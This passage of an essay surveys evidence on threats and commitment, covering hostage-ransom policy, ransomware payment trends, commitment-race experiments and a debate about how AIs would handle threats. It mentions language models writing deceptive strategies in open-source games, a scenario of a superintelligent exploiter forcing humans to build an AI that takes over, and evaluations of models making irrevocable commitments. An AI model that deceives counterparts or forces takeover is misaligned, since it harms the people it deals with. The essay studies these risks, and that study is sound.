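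That calculation is biased against refusal, because it attributes the whole difference in death rates to policy, while Jenkins thinks much of it reflects the jihadists' hatred of the United States. The calculation also leaves out people the groups later kill using the ransom money. But it shows that a policy can deter some threateners and still do more harm than good to the people it is meant to protect. Similarly, refusal stops being worthwhile in the threat game once more than one threatener in five would threaten a known refuser.

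A government is also unusual in that somebody else suffers the punishment for its commitment, which makes refusing easier for the government than for the hostage's family. The United States has never banned families or companies from paying ransoms. Jenkins worked on cases in which private parties paid, though he believes the government shouldn't, and he sees no contradiction.

When one target refuses, threateners may turn to another. Argentina's guerrillas responded to the government's refusal by kidnapping company executives, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Italy and Colombia each banned ransom payments for a while, with little apparent effect. Jenkins warns that a ban may just make negotiations secret. That would make it harder to tell whether the ban was working, since hidden payments would look like refusals.

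### Ransomware

Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals a victim's data so that criminals can demand money for it. It provides more cases to study than kidnapping does. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimates that the share of victims who paid fell from 78.9% in 2022 to 63.8% in 2024 and 28.8% in 2025, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*.

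The number of claimed ransomware attacks rose by 50% in 2025, although attacks should have become less frequent if refusal to pay deterred these criminals. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports that the year's total payments fell by 8%, but Chainalysis expected to identify more payments later. On those figures, criminals earned nearly 40% less per claimed attack.

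That is what we should expect if an attack costs very little. Chainalysis put the median ransom payment in 2025 at nearly $60,000. If an attack cost a gang $3,000, it would break even when only one victim in twenty paid that amount. A moderate fall in the share of victims who pay would reduce profits without making attacks unprofitable. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes a gang, Akira, that attacks many medium-sized companies at low cost and generally demands less than other gangs do. Its victims pay more often than average.

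The figures are also less reliable than they look. Gangs may exaggerate how many victims they have. They also tend to publish the names of victims who haven't paid, so an increase in refusals can by itself make attacks look more common. Payment rates also differ between sources. According to Paganini (2025), in *Ransomware payments hit record low*, 28% of victims paid in early 2024 among clients of Coveware, which helps companies respond to extortion. That is less than half of Chainalysis's overall figure for that year. Coveware's rate fell to 23% in the third quarter of 2025.

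Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that the share of victims who pay reached a new low in the second quarter of 2026. Only 15% of clients paid when criminals had stolen data without locking it. Coveware thinks victims have become more aware of what can go wrong after they pay. When police took down the LockBit gang in 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. In June 2026, a gang called Icarus stole customer records from the software company Klue. Klue's customers remained exposed to extortion even after someone had reportedly paid, because a second criminal group had samples of the data.

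These victims may not be following a rule against giving in to threats, since a consequentialist agent would also refuse if paying did too little to prevent the harm. In the threat game, the target would do better to keep its money if the threatener punished it more than 80% of the time even after being paid. Falling payment rates are therefore better evidence that criminals break their promises than that victims are determined to resist.

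A few victims with a lot to lose can also keep extortion profitable. In the second quarter of 2026, the median payment by Coveware's clients fell by half to $150,000, but the average rose by 176% to almost $1.9 million. Much of the rise came from large payments by law firms after a gang called Silent Ransom threatened to publish their clients' confidential records.

A legal ban on ransom payments would come closer to the kind of commitment theorists have in mind, because it takes away the option of paying. On 3 December 2026, the British government announced such a ban for public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) presents the ban as a way to deter criminals by making these organisations worthless as targets.

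Nobody can yet measure the effect of the UK's planned ban on ransomware payments. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* notes that the government gave no timetable and didn't explain how it would enforce the ban. James Neilson, an executive at a security company, told the magazine that many public bodies already had policies against paying, and that gangs would probably target organisations the ban didn't cover. He also worried that victims who obeyed the ban could face long and expensive disruption.

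The plan may make its results hard to interpret. Medium-sized and large businesses will have to report attacks, which many may not do now. If reporting begins when the ban does, recorded attacks on private companies will rise even if gangs haven't changed their targets. A fair evaluation would need a count of attacks, both on organisations covered by the ban and on those outside it, that didn't depend on the new reports.

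### Racing and looking away

In laboratory experiments, people have mostly been less eager to move first than a simple model of the race predicts. The pairs in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment mostly committed to about half, and many players in Fonseca, Müller and Normann's experiment chose to move late.

Those late movers also provide some indirect evidence about whether people avoid information. In the earlier example of two firms, a firm that goes late while its rival goes early earns $9 instead of $16, so a person who chooses to go late risks being in the position where learning about the opponent is a disadvantage. We can't tell from these experiments whether people would deliberately stay ignorant if they expected someone to threaten them.

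The experiments are also weak evidence about agents with a lot at stake, because the players could lose only a few euros or a small part of their earnings. The software enforced their commitments, which made them firmer than most commitments people can make elsewhere, but they lasted only one round of a game.

One commenter on Kokotajlo's post described something closer to the war between two AIs with different ideas of fairness. He said he knew of several groups of people who were all trying to be rational but had ended up punishing each other indefinitely because they were coordinating on slightly different principles. He gave no details, so this is only an anecdote, but it suggests that people can get stuck in this way without perfect commitment.

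Jenkins describes a long debate among American officials over whether refusing concessions to hostage-takers should also mean refusing to negotiate, or even communicate, with them. Refusing to communicate could make a government harder to pressure, but it also gives up information that might save a hostage.

The kidnapping of the American general James Dozier in Italy shows how useful such information can be. Six months earlier, the same branch of the Red Brigades, a terrorist group, had killed a kidnapped executive after 47 days. The branch's leader knew how to plan a kidnapping but not how to negotiate an end to one, so the authorities had reason to think Dozier also had about 47 days. Italian commandos freed him on the 42nd day.

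The authorities could safely use what they knew about the kidnappers' habits because they were planning a rescue, and the knowledge didn't make them more willing to pay. If they had been deciding whether to pay, they might have given in because of the approaching deadline.

### Disagreement about the human record

Kokotajlo and Wei Dai draw different conclusions from how people handle threats. Wei Dai thinks people are terrible at handling them. Many give in to threats of damnation that he believes are empty, and governments often negotiate with terrorists. He also points out that most philosophers seem inclined to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which he regards as a mistake.

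He worries that an AI that learned from people, or deferred to them, would handle threats no better than people do. It might do worse, because human instincts and traditions may not have prepared people for future threats. The consequences could also be worse. A human exploiter has to keep his victims alive and working and spend effort preventing rebellion, whereas a superintelligent one could demand that its victims build an AI with the exploiter's goals and let that AI take over.

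Kokotajlo agrees that people are bad at this but points out that society mostly works. Most people would probably pay to free a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping isn't a major problem outside failed states, because governments suppress it. Governments also make a milder threat, to jail people who don't pay taxes or obey the law. If AIs were only as competent as people, he would expect them to argue, perhaps fight occasionally, and eventually establish norms and a stable government.

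He is still worried, and thinks much of the risk of a terrible conflict could come from AIs that defer to people and AIs that people build as simple consequentialists. But he expects most advanced AIs to handle threats better than people do, and notes that they could learn from history which ideas of fairness have worked between different cultures.

The kidnapping evidence supports Kokotajlo's explanation of why society copes. American families routinely pay kidnappers, sometimes with help from the FBI, yet kidnapping for ransom remains uncommon in the United States. Jenkins attributes this to the high chance that kidnappers will be caught and severely punished, which deters them even when families are likely to pay.

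But this protection depends on an authority stronger than the threatener. Ransomware gangs often work from countries where their victims' police can't arrest them, and they have kept attacking even as payments have become rarer. The first powerful AIs might have no authority above them either. So I think the human record is reassuring mainly about a world where such an authority already exists, and it is much weaker evidence of how agents would behave while still competing to establish one.

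### Language models that read each other's strategies

Software agents can already show each other how they will decide, but using that information has been difficult. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which people submitted programs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program received its opponent's code, but analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. For a later tournament, the organisers gave programs a safe way to simulate their opponents instead.

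Language models can both read and write such programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well leading open and closed models could predict and classify programs' strategies. They also had models submit programs to play against each other, in pairs and in evolving populations. Some of the resulting strategies were cooperative, some maximised their own payoff, and some were deceptive.

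The deceptive strategies matter here because many proposals for avoiding commitment races rely on agents reading each other's code. An agent that can read a program's full code may still misunderstand what it will do, particularly if the program's author wants to mislead. The study appeared in December 2025, so we can't learn from it whether the models of 2026 are better at spotting or writing such tricks.

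In a normal dictator game, one player decides how to divide some money and the other has to accept the result. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, players describe their strategies in ordinary prose instead of code, and a language model interprets them. When the strategies are open, the model can recognise that both are to cooperate on similar conditions, which makes them less brittle than Tennenholtz's programs. But the players have to trust the model's interpretation, and somebody might find wording that sounds cooperative but permits an exception.

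None of this shows how a model would respond to a threat. A recipient in a dictator game cannot punish a low offer. The surrogate-goal experiment did present models with threats, but it used older models and told them to vary their answers, so it is weak evidence of how readily today's models would give in, or whether they would make threats themselves.

Models in these games also have nothing real to lose. A model that gives sensible advice about a fictional dispute may behave differently if it controls money and expects its opponents to study its policy. But these tests have an advantage over experiments with people, because researchers can run the same model many times with one detail changed and see what affects its decision.

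### Tests for reasoning that rules out SPIs

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk have begun testing whether models would make commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, lists several kinds of failure that the tests are meant to find:

- A model makes or recommends a commitment that could rule out SPIs, perhaps because the user asked for it.
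- It doesn't suggest an SPI in a situation where one would clearly help.
- It misunderstands what an SPI is, even when it has a definition.
- It rejects an SPI because of confused reasoning, or is too confident about questions that experts still dispute.
- It makes an important decision without looking into SPIs first, though it has the time and tools to do so.

These tests are hard to score because an agent can have good reasons to turn down an SPI, such as the risk of inviting higher demands. DiGiovanni therefore wants to count only unambiguous mistakes. He discusses what should qualify as one in *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (2026), a guide for people who might want to help with the tests.

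In the agenda, published in April 2026, he reported that current models were mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even when the researchers gave them a lot of background. He called this evidence anecdotal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* mentions a brief report on the first tests of models' willingness to make such commitments, and a benchmark still under construction. The update gives no scores and says a staff shortage is holding the work back.

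The researchers plan to start with conversations and move on to negotiations between models that delegate decisions to other agents. They then hope to use more realistic settings, such as Welfare Diplomacy, a version of the board game Diplomacy that also rewards players for looking after their own populations. They also want to test whether giving a model good material about SPIs improves its behaviour. If it does, some failures may be due only to unfamiliarity with an obscure idea, and developers could correct them with little effort.

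DiGiovanni expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and he is unsure how much we can learn about future models from current ones. A low failure rate would be only partly reassuring, because a model that handled 99 negotiations well could still make an irrevocable commitment in the hundredth.
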